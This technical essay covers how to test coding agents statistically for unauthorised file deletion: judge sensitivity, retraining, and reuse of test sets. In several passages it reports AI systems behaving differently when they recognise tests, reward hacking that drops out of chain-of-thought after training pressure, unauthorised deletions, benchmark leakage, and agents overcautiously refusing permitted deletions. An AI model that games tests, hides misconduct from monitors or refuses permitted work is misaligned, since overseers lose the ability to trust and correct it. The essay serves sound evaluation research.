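An agent good enough to pass the test will produce few real failures for checking the judge. Anthropic collected its 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later. With so few cases, the judge's true miss rate could be as high as about 28% at 95% confidence. These cases also leave out failures nobody noticed, which may be the ones a judge is most likely to miss.

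People can also review a random sample of the trials that the judge did not flag, since any failure it missed is among those trials. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) shows how to calculate exact bounds from such a sample. But ruling out missed failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 reviews, as many as judging the whole test by hand.

A program can detect deletions by comparing the files before and after each trial and listing everything that disappeared or changed. People then only have to decide whether the user had allowed each change. The comparison could miss anything outside the files it covers, such as a deleted cloud folder or database. Gan and colleagues found a similar limit in one collection of code-repair runs. A hidden set of tests decided whether the agent had succeeded, but the results never appeared in the record of the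 run, and none of the model judges could assess these runs reliably.

Developers can also insert known deletions into the records and count how many of these planted failures the judge catches. By the zero-failure formula, a judge that catches all of 14 planted failures has a sensitivity of at least 80% on failures of that kind, at 95% confidence. Showing 95% sensitivity requires catching all of 59. The planted failures should go through the whole process, from the record of the trial to the final verdict, because the ordering agent's judge would have looked much better if its notes had counted as detections.

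The claim about the agent has to account for the uncertainty in this estimate, so *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) does not treat a judge with no observed misses as perfect. Suppose the judge catches all 20 planted failures. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the developer can use 97.5% confidence for each of the two bounds. The judge's sensitivity is then at least 83%, and the agent needs 4,435 clean trials.

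The main doubt is whether planted failures resemble natural ones. Auto mode's miss rate was three times as high for real unauthorised actions as for synthetic data leaks, though these were also different kinds of failure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested its monitors on 11 natural failures. The monitors caught only one of three invented figures and ranked the failures as no more suspicious than healthy runs. A five-line program that checked whether the agent had finished caught all seven cases where the agent had silently stopped.

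*DataTrace* (2026) compared injected faults in data systems with ten real incidents. The two sets shared no fault types, but three models tested on finding the causes ranked in the same order on both. The best model found the cause of 43% of the injected faults and 70% of the real ones, so injected faults can also be harder to diagnose than natural ones. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used synthetic violations to develop its detectors but excluded them from the final evaluation. This precaution is sensible, but it requires enough natural failures to evaluate the detectors.

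The developer should plant both failures that are easy to spot, such as a command that wipes the whole home directory, and harder ones, such as a clean-up that removes one folder too many. If the planted failures cover every kind, the developer can measure sensitivity separately for each kind and use the lowest figure as a safe value for *s*, whatever mix of failures occurs naturally. Failures from earlier versions are good templates for new planted failures, though retraining may change how failures look.

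Having two people review the same trials independently gives another check. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two reviewers read the same 80 conversations. The first reported defects in 15 and the second in 9, with 8 in common. The first reviewer therefore found 8 of the second's 9, and the second found 8 of the first's 15. These fractions estimate the reviewers' sensitivities only if their misses are unrelated. Zhao points out that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share.

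### When a model recognises a test

Even a perfect judge cannot detect a failure that happens only outside the test. Suppose the agent recognises a share *r* of trials as tests. It fails at rate *a* in those trials and at rate *b* in the others, and *b* is also its rate in actual use. If recognition is equally likely in every scenario, the test measures

$$p_{\text{test}}=ra+(1-r)b$$

The gap between the failure rate in use and the failure rate under test is *r*(*b* − *a*). This gap does not depend on the number of trials, so a larger test estimates the failure rate under test more precisely but does not bring it closer to the rate in use.

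If the agent never fails when it recognises a test, recognition has the same effect as a judge with sensitivity 1 − *r*. At an *r* of 26%, the developer needs 4,047 clean trials. If the agent recognises every trial, no number of clean trials is enough. A low overall *r* is not necessarily reassuring, because the most dangerous scenarios may also look the most artificial. The earlier agent, which fails only in a risky 1% of tasks, would pass a test of any size if it recognised just those tasks and behaved perfectly in them.

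Models can often distinguish tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of tests and real conversations. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family.

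Models may not distinguish tests from real use when nobody asks them to. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study that looked for internal signs that a model recognised a test. It found them in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. Explicit remarks in a model's written reasoning are easier to look for, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats their frequency as only a lower bound on recognition, because a model may recognise a test without writing so.

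The effect on behaviour is less consistent. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning suggested it was being tested, and in 39% of the others. Recognising a test may not have made it safer, since a more obvious hazard could both look more like a test and prompt more caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but carried out the unsafe instruction.

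Experiments that directly change a model's recognition that it is being tested are better evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes one where Anthropic suppressed internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the effect varied in size and direction between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did.

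The bias can also make an agent look worse than it is. An agent that treats a directory of obviously fake files as a simulation might delete them more freely than it would delete a user's real files. A developer therefore cannot correct the results by a standard factor.

### Checking for differences between tests and use

The most direct precaution is to use real requests and realistic files in the test scenarios, so that they are hard to distinguish from real use. The developer can then ask the model to tell the two apart. Li and colleagues argue that a model that cannot tell them apart when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test. The real conversations they used came from public sources and may differ from any one company's traffic.

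Tests built from real conversations can still contain clues that they are tests. Li and colleagues took real conversations and replaced up to nine of the last messages with ones written by a new model. How test-like the result seemed still depended on which model had written the original conversation. Tests that replay old sessions with a new model, as OpenAI's do, may therefore contain traces of the old one.

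A developer can also run the same risky scenarios with and without signs of a test, such as a folder named "benchmark", and compare the failure rates. A difference would show that the signs matter. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the agent behaves the same outside tests, because it may respond to clues the developer has not thought of. The comparison needs scenarios in which the agent fails often enough to measure.

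Records from actual use avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they are hard to turn into failure rates. Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions where users approved commands themselves and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. These are not rates for all use, because Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm. To estimate the coding agent's failure rate, the developer would need a random sample of sessions, a judge that catches a known share of failures, and a record of which files existed beforehand.

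If the failure rate is clearly higher in use than in the test, the agent may have recognised the test, but the test may also have included too few risky scenarios, or its judge may have missed more failures. Replaying the failed sessions can help separate these explanations. If the agent often fails in the replays and the judge catches the failures, the original test probably lacked such scenarios. If the agent rarely fails, the test conditions may be changing its behaviour, but the original failures could also have happened by chance in scenarios where the agent usually succeeds.

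## What retraining does to earlier test results

If an agent deletes files in a test, its developer will usually train it not to do so again. The training may make the agent safer, but the 95% bound no longer applies, because it was based entirely on trials of the old weights.

### Why a bound belongs to one version

When engineers repair a conventional program, they can often limit what the repair affects. If they change a function that the clean-up command uses, they can check that no other command calls it and expect the rest of the program to behave as before. A language model uses largely the same weights for every request, and training on one example adjusts many of them.

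Some calculus shows how the effects spread. Let *L(x)* be the training loss on example *x*, a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to the desired one. One training step moves the weights by −*η*∇*L(x)*, where *η* is the size of the step. The failure probability in some other scenario *s* then changes by approximately

$$\Delta\theta(s)\approx-\eta\,\nabla\theta(s)\cdot\nabla L(x)$$

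If the adjustment that helps with the training example also helps in scenario *s*, the product of the two gradients is positive and the agent becomes safer in *s*. The agent becomes more dangerous there if the product is negative, and its safety stays the same only if the product is zero, which ordinary training does nothing to ensure. The developer cannot calculate the product for scenarios nobody has thought of, and the approximation becomes unreliable over the many steps of a real training run.

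Training is not fully repeatable either. The US Department of Defense's manual for testing AI-enabled systems, DoD (2024), tells testers to allow for training runs that produce different models from the same inputs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular task. Their safety test results varied surprisingly, even after seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up. A developer who tests one retrained model and then repeats the training to produce the model for release has therefore not tested the released model.

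Reynolds argues that applying one system's test result to another requires separate evidence that the two match in the relevant respects, and warns against relying on a shared label such as "the model". Two versions of a coding agent may well have the same product name. Zhao adds that changes to the system, its use and its judge can each invalidate a different part of a claim. Retraining can lead to all three changes. Users may give a more capable agent riskier tasks, and a judge that worked well on the old agent's records may miss failures in the new agent's records.

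### Four possible results of a fix

Suppose the developer trains the invented agent from earlier, which fails in about 25 of every 100,000 tasks, on a failure involving a home-directory script. The training might fix the problem for all such scripts or only for those that closely resemble the example. It might also cause failures in other tasks, or leave the old failures in place but make them harder to detect. The table shows one invented case of each outcome.

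| Result of training | Failures per 100,000 tasks | Failures the judge detects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8 | 19.8 |
| Fixes all home-directory scripts | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Fixes a tenth of these scripts | 22.8 | 18.2 |
| Fixes all these scripts, but raises the failure rate in ordinary edits to 1 in 1,000 | 101.8 | 81.4 |
| Fixes nothing, but lowers the judge's sensitivity from 80% to 20% | 24.8 | 5.0 |

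The judge would report 3.8 failures with a complete fix and 5.0 with no fix, so the developer could hardly distinguish the two by the number of detected failures alone.

One successful rerun of the scenario that failed would be weak evidence that retraining fixed the failure. The agent fails with these scripts one time in five, so a single rerun would succeed 80% of the time even if training had changed nothing. It would take 14 reruns, all successful, to bring the chance of such a result without any change below 5%, and they would be evidence about that scenario only.

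### General and narrow fixes

A very small amount of training can sometimes fix a whole class of failures. In one experiment, *Safety at One Shot* (2026) damaged a model by fine-tuning it on database queries mixed with 100 harmful examples, then trained it on a single example of safe behaviour. The share of attacks that succeeded returned to its level before the damage, and the model wrote database queries as accurately as before. One safe example was enough regardless of the number of harmful examples, and the result held across different models.

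This is good evidence that a fix can generalize well beyond its training example, but the experiment restored a habit of refusal the model had already learned. A coding agent that has never learned to check where HOME points may have no such habit to restore. The repaired model was also only as safe as the original, which may have failed far more often than 1 time in 1,000.

To find out whether a fix is narrow, testers have to try variations on the original failure. *PatchBench* (2026) does this for activation patching, which repairs a model by altering its internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. The test set contains 400 hand-verified failures in which a model gave harmful help. For each one, *PatchBench* checks two things that a general safety score doesn't measure: whether the repair still works when the harmful request has different wording, formatting or language,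 and whether the model still responds normally to harmless requests that look similar.

The same approach would suit a retrained coding agent. If the original failure involved a script that redefined HOME to create a temporary directory, the developer could test the agent on scripts that redefine other variables or change HOME inside a loop. The harmless counterparts would include scripts that only read HOME, and requests to delete a temporary directory that the user does want to remove.

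### New failures elsewhere

An update that improves a model overall can still make it fail at tasks it used to handle. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared older and newer versions of open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted negative flips, questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

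| Programming test | Problems the old version solved | Of these, problems the new version got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 43–125 per update | 10–17 per update |
| MBPP | 121–296 per update | 17–40 per update |

Every update therefore broke at least 8% of the correct HumanEval solutions and nearly 6% of those on MBPP. If an update caused unauthorised deletions at even a fiftieth of those rates, a claim of fewer than 1 deletion in 1,000 tasks would no longer hold.

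These figures probably overstate how much the models' reliability changed. Each version answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next piece of text, so a slight shift in the probabilities of two almost equally likely answers could count as a flip. Sheng and Lu cite Cacioli, who argues that repeated sampling measures such changes more reliably. Sheng and Lu also compared whole new releases, which may differ much more than two versions separated by a small fine-tune.

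Sheng and Lu found that the old version's low confidence in an answer did not fully explain why the answer flipped after an update, and that it explained flips less well on harder tasks. Developers therefore can't catch every answer that an update breaks by checking only those in which the old version had low confidence.

Small fine-tunes can also cause new failures. Fraser and colleagues call it a known problem that fine-tuning removes a model's safety features even when the training data contains nothing harmful, and they suspect most well-meaning developers don't realise this. A company that fine-tunes a coding agent on its programming style might therefore make the agent less cautious about deleting files, even though none of the data involves deletion.

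Fine-tuning on bad examples in one area can cause misbehaviour in many others. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines models that misbehaved in ways unrelated to programming after researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code. It attributes this to damage to the internal structures that the models' good behaviour depends on. Few developers would deliberately train on insecure code, but a large collection of real programming sessions is likely to contain some.

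Retraining can also overcorrect. Some models abandon a correct answer as soon as the user objects, so developers train them to stand firm. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that such training can also make a model less willing to correct a wrong answer when the user supplies real evidence. Similarly, a coding agent trained to be wary of deletions might refuse one that the user has clearly permitted. That would not count as a failure under the definition used here, but annoyed users might give the agent broader permissions to make it cooperate, and it would then no longer be running under the conditions the developer tested.

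Developers usually look for new failures with regression tests, which check that things that used to work still do. These tests easily miss a small increase in the failure rate on a common kind of task. In the table of invented results, the probability of failure on an ordinary edit rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. A regression test with 500 ordinary edits would find no failures 61% of the time, even though the agent's overall failure rate has quadrupled.

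### Failures that become harder to detect

Many reasoning models write out their thoughts before they act, and developers monitor this text, known as the chain of thought, for signs of misconduct. If training penalises those signs, the model may stop writing them without changing what it does.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes measurements of this effect from a small training run that was not part of any product. The run put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google tracked signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the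 reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number that the model openly discussed would have fallen by about 10%. A judge that read only the reasoning could then have reported an improvement even though hacking had increased, and one that searched for particular words could have reported an even larger improvement.

The change would also increase the number of trials a test needs. Suppose a judge catches every failure that the agent mentions in its reasoning and no others, and that failures go unmentioned as often as in Google's run. Before training, the judge's sensitivity is 88.8%, and supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 takes 3,373 clean trials. After training, its sensitivity is 63.6%, and the same claim takes 4,709. A developer who didn't know the judge had become less sensitive, and ran the original number of trials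 on the new version, would have evidence only for a failure rate below about 1 in 716.

Google has fairly good evidence that this pressure caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. In a comparable run after Google stopped exposing the reasoning to the pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. But this comparison does not establish that the pressure also caused the increase in hacking.

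Anthropic has accidentally exposed some of its models' reasoning to training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function, which scores the model's work during training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate, earlier error affected far fewer training episodes for Opus 4.6. Anthropic was therefore mistaken for some time about what its training rewarded, though exposure alone does not prove that these models learned to hide anything.

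Applying penalties only to the final answer may not solve the problem. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes a programming task that the model could pass only by altering the program that checked its answer or by reading the correct answer from that program. The researchers penalised output that either contained the words "ground truth" or mentioned that the model had read the checking program. They never penalised the reasoning, but according to the title, such training can make the reasoning less informative too.

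If a developer penalises a coding agent for reporting deletions, the agent might stop mentioning them anywhere. Comparing the files before and after each trial reveals deletions whether or not the agent mentions them.

### Whether a small update needs a full retest

On the strictest view, any change to the weights resets the count of failure-free trials to zero, because the statistical formulas apply only if every trial tests the same system, and nobody has yet tested the new one. The strict rule also prevents a developer close to a release date from deciding that a change was too small to matter.

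At the invented price of $1 per trial, a developer who retrains the agent every week would spend about $156,000 a year on zero-failure tests for a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and about $15.6 million a year for a target of 1 in 100,000.

Strict retesting would also delay good updates. An agent that fails in 1 of 10,000 tasks has a 26% chance of failing a zero-failure test with a target of 1 in 1,000. Even if all 52 of the year's updates were that good, the developer would hold back 13 or 14 of them. Some of those might fix serious faults, and users would have to keep using the more dangerous version in the meantime.

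The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, makes a similar case for speed. It warns that treating AI like traditional hardware would cause unnecessary delays, and supports rapid improvements based on user feedback. But it also says that models retrained under operational conditions require regression testing, and reports experts' concern that performance could change significantly with every update.

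Zhao suggests light monitoring between releases and a fuller test after a material change, instead of an equally extensive test every time. Someone must then decide which changes are material. The obvious criteria are how large the change is, how well the developer understands it and how much harm a failure could do.

The size of an update is hard to judge. The number of training examples is a poor guide, because in *Safety at One Shot* a single example changed how a model responded to a range of harmful requests. A more promising measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to possible outputs. Sheng and Lu cite one study that found it a strong and consistent predictor of how much a model forgets during fine-tuning, and another that found its value limited and inconsistent. In their own comparisons, no measure was best for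 every task or every update. Their measures also require access to a model's internal workings, which outside assessors of closed models generally lack.

Developers cannot judge the importance of a change they don't know about, and a company that builds a coding agent on another firm's model may not know when that firm has retrained it. Zhao cites a study that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. The training accidents at Anthropic suggest that even a model's own developer can misjudge what has changed, so it would be prudent to treat any poorly understood update as a large one.

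The possible harm is easier to assess. An agent that works only on disposable copies of files can reasonably receive a lighter check than one with access to personal directories, as long as its permissions don't change.

The strict view is right that, after a short regression test, the developer cannot honestly claim that testing alone has shown the new agent to delete files in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. Matching the amount of testing to the size of the change is still a sensible way to spend a limited budget, provided the developer discloses that the new version has had only a lighter check. To make a numerical claim about the new version without a full test, the developer needs a justified method for deciding how much the old results count.

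Meanwhile, the developer can keep the tested version available for risky work. Sheng and Lu tried a system that sends questions back to the old model when the new one seems likely to get them wrong, though they present it only as a proof of concept. For the coding agent, the developer would have to test the two versions working together, because a claim about the old version covers only the tasks it was tested on, and it may fail far more often on risky tasks than on average.

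### What current rules require

The DoD manual, which took effect in December 2024, covers operational tests, meaning tests under realistic conditions of use. The manager of each programme must decide which criteria will trigger further operational tests once a system is in service. The manual does not set a size of change that automatically requires a new test. Test plans must state when, how and how often the models are trained, including any training during the tests. They must also specify the regression tests and other checks that follow training, and explain how changes in performance relate to earlier results.

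Other requirements help testers deal with unexpected changes. Programmes need a plan to monitor changes in a system's design or surroundings that may require more testing. Testers must reserve data that the developers never see, and support ways of returning to an earlier version if problems appear. Under the manual, they should also consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for different hardware, which can change its behaviour without further training.

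These rules would not apply to a coding agent built on a large language model, even if the armed forces used it, because the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until methods for testing them mature.

DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. It acknowledges that rapid changes in a system's configuration make it harder to generalise from any particular test. To address this, it mainly recommends involving testers from the beginning and continuing to evaluate the system as it changes. It too leaves fuller treatment of generative AI and reinforcement learning to later editions.

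The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the planned changes to an AI device, explains how it will retrain and test each new version, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the new version meets the agreed criteria. Significant changes outside the plan generally need a new application.

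Under this arrangement, the manufacturer still has to run the test but doesn't have to submit another application. The arrangement also sets the pass mark before anyone has seen the results, which removes the temptation to adjust it afterwards. The developer of a coding agent could voluntarily do the same by publishing, before the next round of training, which updates will get a full test and what result would stop a release.

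## Testing a retrained model

After retraining the coding agent to fix a failure, the developer can rerun the scenarios in which the old version failed, then run regression tests on tasks the old version handled, and finally run the agent on a fresh random sample of tasks. The reruns and regression tests come first because they take fewer resources and can quickly show that a version isn't worth a full test, but only the random sample supports a claim about the failure rate in use. Pan and colleagues similarly treat retraining as a repair, after which the system has to qualify again.

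### Rerunning the failed scenarios

If the developer runs the failed scenario 149 times without a failure, then by the zero-failure formula, the agent's failure probability in that scenario is below 1 in 50 at 95% confidence. The old version failed with home-directory scripts one time in five, so this is good evidence of an improvement, but only in that scenario.

The developer can learn more from the same number of runs by drawing 149 different home-directory scripts at random and running each once. If none fails, the average failure rate for this kind of script is below 1 in 50. Such scripts make up 0.1% of tasks, so they would cause at most 2 failures per 100,000 tasks, compared with 20 before. The scripts must differ from those used in training. Running the original scenario many times is still worthwhile, because the fix may work there only most of the time.

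### Regression tests

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of regression tests that covers a system's main uses and past failures. The tests run automatically whenever the model, its prompts or its source documents change. They check for problems such as weaker refusals or new factual errors and ignore harmless differences in wording.

*AgentDevel* (2026), a release procedure for agents, counts the tasks that change from pass to fail and from fail to pass, and uses both counts to decide whether to release a new version. When an agent's output varies, some of these changes are due to chance. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each of 500 regression tasks, it will fail at least one of them 39% of the time, even if retraining changed nothing. So a new failure is a reason to run that task many times with both versions before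 blaming the update.

Regression tests can show which abilities an update has weakened. *ReCatcher* (2025), which tests models that write Python code, found that GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at handling missing declarations and imports.

New errors can do extra harm when users have learned where the old version was reliable. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked paid workers to play a game with an AI assistant whose accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. When the improved assistant made mistakes on cases the old one had handled correctly, the workers earned less than they would have with the old one. Users of a coding agent may check its clean-up commands but not its ordinary edits, so regression tests should include plenty of tasks that users no longer check.

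### A fresh random sample

Before the final test, the developer freezes every part of the new version, including its instructions, tools and filters. They then draw 2,995 new tasks from the operational profile and run each once. If none fails, the developer can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes a procedure that keeps the old version in service if the new one does not pass. Any repair counts as a new attempt and needs new test data, unless the developer planned a valid multi-stage test in advance.

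The tasks have to be new because the formula assumes they had no influence on the agent. Suppose an agent always fails on 1 in every 500 tasks and never on the others. A random sample of 3,000 tasks will include about six that it fails. The developer trains the agent on those six, reruns the same 3,000 tasks and finds no failures. If the training fixed only those six failures, the agent still fails on about 1 in 500 tasks, but the formula would wrongly put its failure rate below 1 in 1,000. On 3,000 new tasks, the agent would have only a 0.25% chance of no failures.

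Test tasks can also end up in training data without the tester's knowledge. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base a problem from HumanEval, a public programming test. The model answered it and then wrote out the next four problems, including a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of the HumanEval problems with their reference solutions, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models. This penalty is harsh, since the model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway.

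Agents show signs of the same problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker in which Kimi K3.1's output included rules from a test's hidden grading program in 23% of its attempts. The model kept following such a rule after the auditors changed the task to contradict it. A coding agent could similarly learn which files a familiar test protects without becoming more careful with other files.

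Private usage logs are a safer source of test tasks, but developers also like to train on them, so they should set some logs aside for testing before training begins. Ideally, they would set aside all the tasks from a given user or code repository, since those tasks are often related.

### Retraining until a version passes

Using new tasks for every test does not protect against a developer who keeps retraining until some version passes. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the formula for this risk. If each of *G* unacceptable versions independently has a probability *η* of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

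$$1-(1-\eta)^G$$

Suppose the developer tests 20 versions, each with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. Each version has a 5% chance of passing a test of 2,995 trials, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes and the developer releases it, even though it is no better than the versions that failed.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% risk among the planned tests. With 20 versions, each gets 0.25%, and a zero-failure test at that level needs 5,989 trials, about twice as many as at 5%. The longer test also lowers a good agent's chance of passing, from 74% to 55% if its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Allowing one failure raises this chance to 80% but requires about 8,200 trials.

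A developer who doesn't know how many versions there will be can use a series of shrinking shares. Sun and colleagues give test number *r* a share of the total risk *δ* equal to

$$\delta_r=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 r^2}$$

These shares add up to *δ*, however many tests there are. (Sun and colleagues first set aside a small part of the total for uncertainty about a reference method.) With a total risk of 5%, the coding agent would need 3,492 clean trials for its first version, 9,481 for its twentieth and 11,391 for its fifty-second.

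Sun and colleagues tested their method on two AI systems that analyse data, while a language model repeatedly proposed changes to them. The systems were supposed to reach a false positive conclusion no more than 5% of the time. Without checks, their error rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With the method, the error rates stayed at or below 4.5%, and the systems kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best acceptable updates would have given. Fixed code made the decisions here, so the researchers could run many tests without calling a language model. Tests of a coding agent are much more expensive.

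Whether a developer needs such a correction depends on what they want to promise. The uncorrected test limits the risk for each version separately, so if a developer tests 52 versions a year and all are exactly at the target failure rate, two or three will probably pass. A developer who wants to promise that no unacceptable version will ever pass needs to limit the total risk across all versions.

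*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) proposes a compromise that limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. In its simulations, the limit is 0.2 bad approvals in a window of 15 steps. Once a test leaves the window, later tests can use the risk that was allotted to it. With an endless window, the available risk would only shrink, and good updates would eventually have little chance of approval.

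Sending fewer versions to the final test usually reduces the amount of testing needed. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search among 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than the rules allowed. Testing all 100 on the same data without a correction led to the release of a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted risk by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. Choosing one candidate on separate development data, and testing only that one, also kept the risk within the 5% target. The coding agent's developer can compare as many versions as they like in the reruns and regression tests, as long as only the chosen version is tested on the random sample.

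### Reusing a test set

Good test tasks can be scarce, so developers are tempted to reuse the same set for the next version. Even if they never train on it, their choices can gradually fit the model to that set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with random data. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and one of two labels, chosen at random with equal probability, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept attributes that happened to correlate with the label in the same direction in both the training set and the test set. A model that combined 500 of them scored over 63% on the test set.

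Over several years, a public benchmark can develop the same problem as a reused test set, even if every developer acts in good faith. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that this happens because researchers keep the techniques that do well on a popular benchmark. It recommends holding back some items for later evaluations.

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets developers reuse a test set by limiting what they can learn from it. The algorithm compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the test set. If the two are close, it reports only the training score. Otherwise it reports the test score with random noise added, and uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops reporting scores.

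Thresholdout worked well in the experiment with random data, but it is poorly suited to rare failures. In that experiment, its reported scores could be off by 4 percentage points, 40 times the coding agent's target failure rate. The number of test items it needs grows with 1/*τ*², where *τ* is the acceptable error. For an error of 1 in 1,000, that factor alone is a million.

Telling the developer only whether each version passed is more practical. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that does this and calculates how large the test set must be. Measuring one model's accuracy to within one percentage point at 99.99% confidence requires about 46,000 labelled examples. Testing 32 models on the same set requires about 63,000 if the developer sees no results along the way, and about 157,000 if the developer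 learns after each test whether the model passed.

The last figure is higher because each result can influence what the developer does next. After *H* tests there are 2ᴴ possible sequences of passes and failures, and each could lead to a different model. The system therefore divides the permitted risk by 2ᴴ. If it replaces the test set as soon as a model passes, all earlier tests on the current set must have been failures, so dividing by *H* is enough.

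The table applies these rules to 20 versions of the coding agent, with a total risk of 5% and a zero-failure test for each version.

| Test tasks | What the developer learns | Clean trials per version | Different tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New for every version | Everything | 5,989 | 119,780 |
| Same for all versions | Nothing until the end | 5,989 | 5,989 |
| Same until a version passes, then new | Pass or fail | 5,989 | 5,989 for each set |
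| Same for all versions | Pass or fail | 16,851 | 16,851 |

Reuse reduces the number of tasks but not the number of runs, since every version still has to attempt every task. If tasks from a usage log cost almost nothing and each run costs $1, drawing new tasks every time is cheaper than running 16,851 trials per version. Reuse makes more sense when engineers have to build each scenario by hand. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops further methods for small test sets and notes that successive versions of a model tend to be highly correlated.

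A developer who will reuse a test set also can't see which tasks failed, which they need to know to repair the agent. One solution is to rotate the test sets. A separate team holds the current set and reports only whether each version passes. When the set has reached its limit, the team gives it to the developers for training and regression tests, and draws a new one. Renggli and colleagues built an alarm into their system that signals when a new set is needed. Rotation also keeps the test tasks up to date as people start using the agent for different work.

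### Comparing the old and new versions

A retrained model can pass the final test and still be worse than the version it replaced. If the old version failed in 1 of 10,000 tasks and the new one fails in 1 of 1,500, the new one meets a target of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 tasks but fails almost seven times as often as the old one. The developer can truthfully claim to have met the target, but would need much more evidence to claim that the update made the agent safer.

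For two versions with failure rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the approximate number of trials needed for each version is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer needs about 47,000 trials of each version to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. In those trials, the old version would fail about 47 times and the new one about 24 times. A larger improvement is easier to detect, so distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 11,000 trials of each.

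The comparison needs far fewer runs if the developer makes a narrower claim. If retraining cuts the failure rate on home-directory scripts from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10, about 200 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Those runs would not show whether ordinary edits had become more dangerous.

Developers may instead look for a statistically significant increase in failures and release the update if they find none. This is risky because a small test will usually miss even a large increase. If retraining doubles the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, a test with 2,995 trials of each version will miss the change more than 70% of the time.

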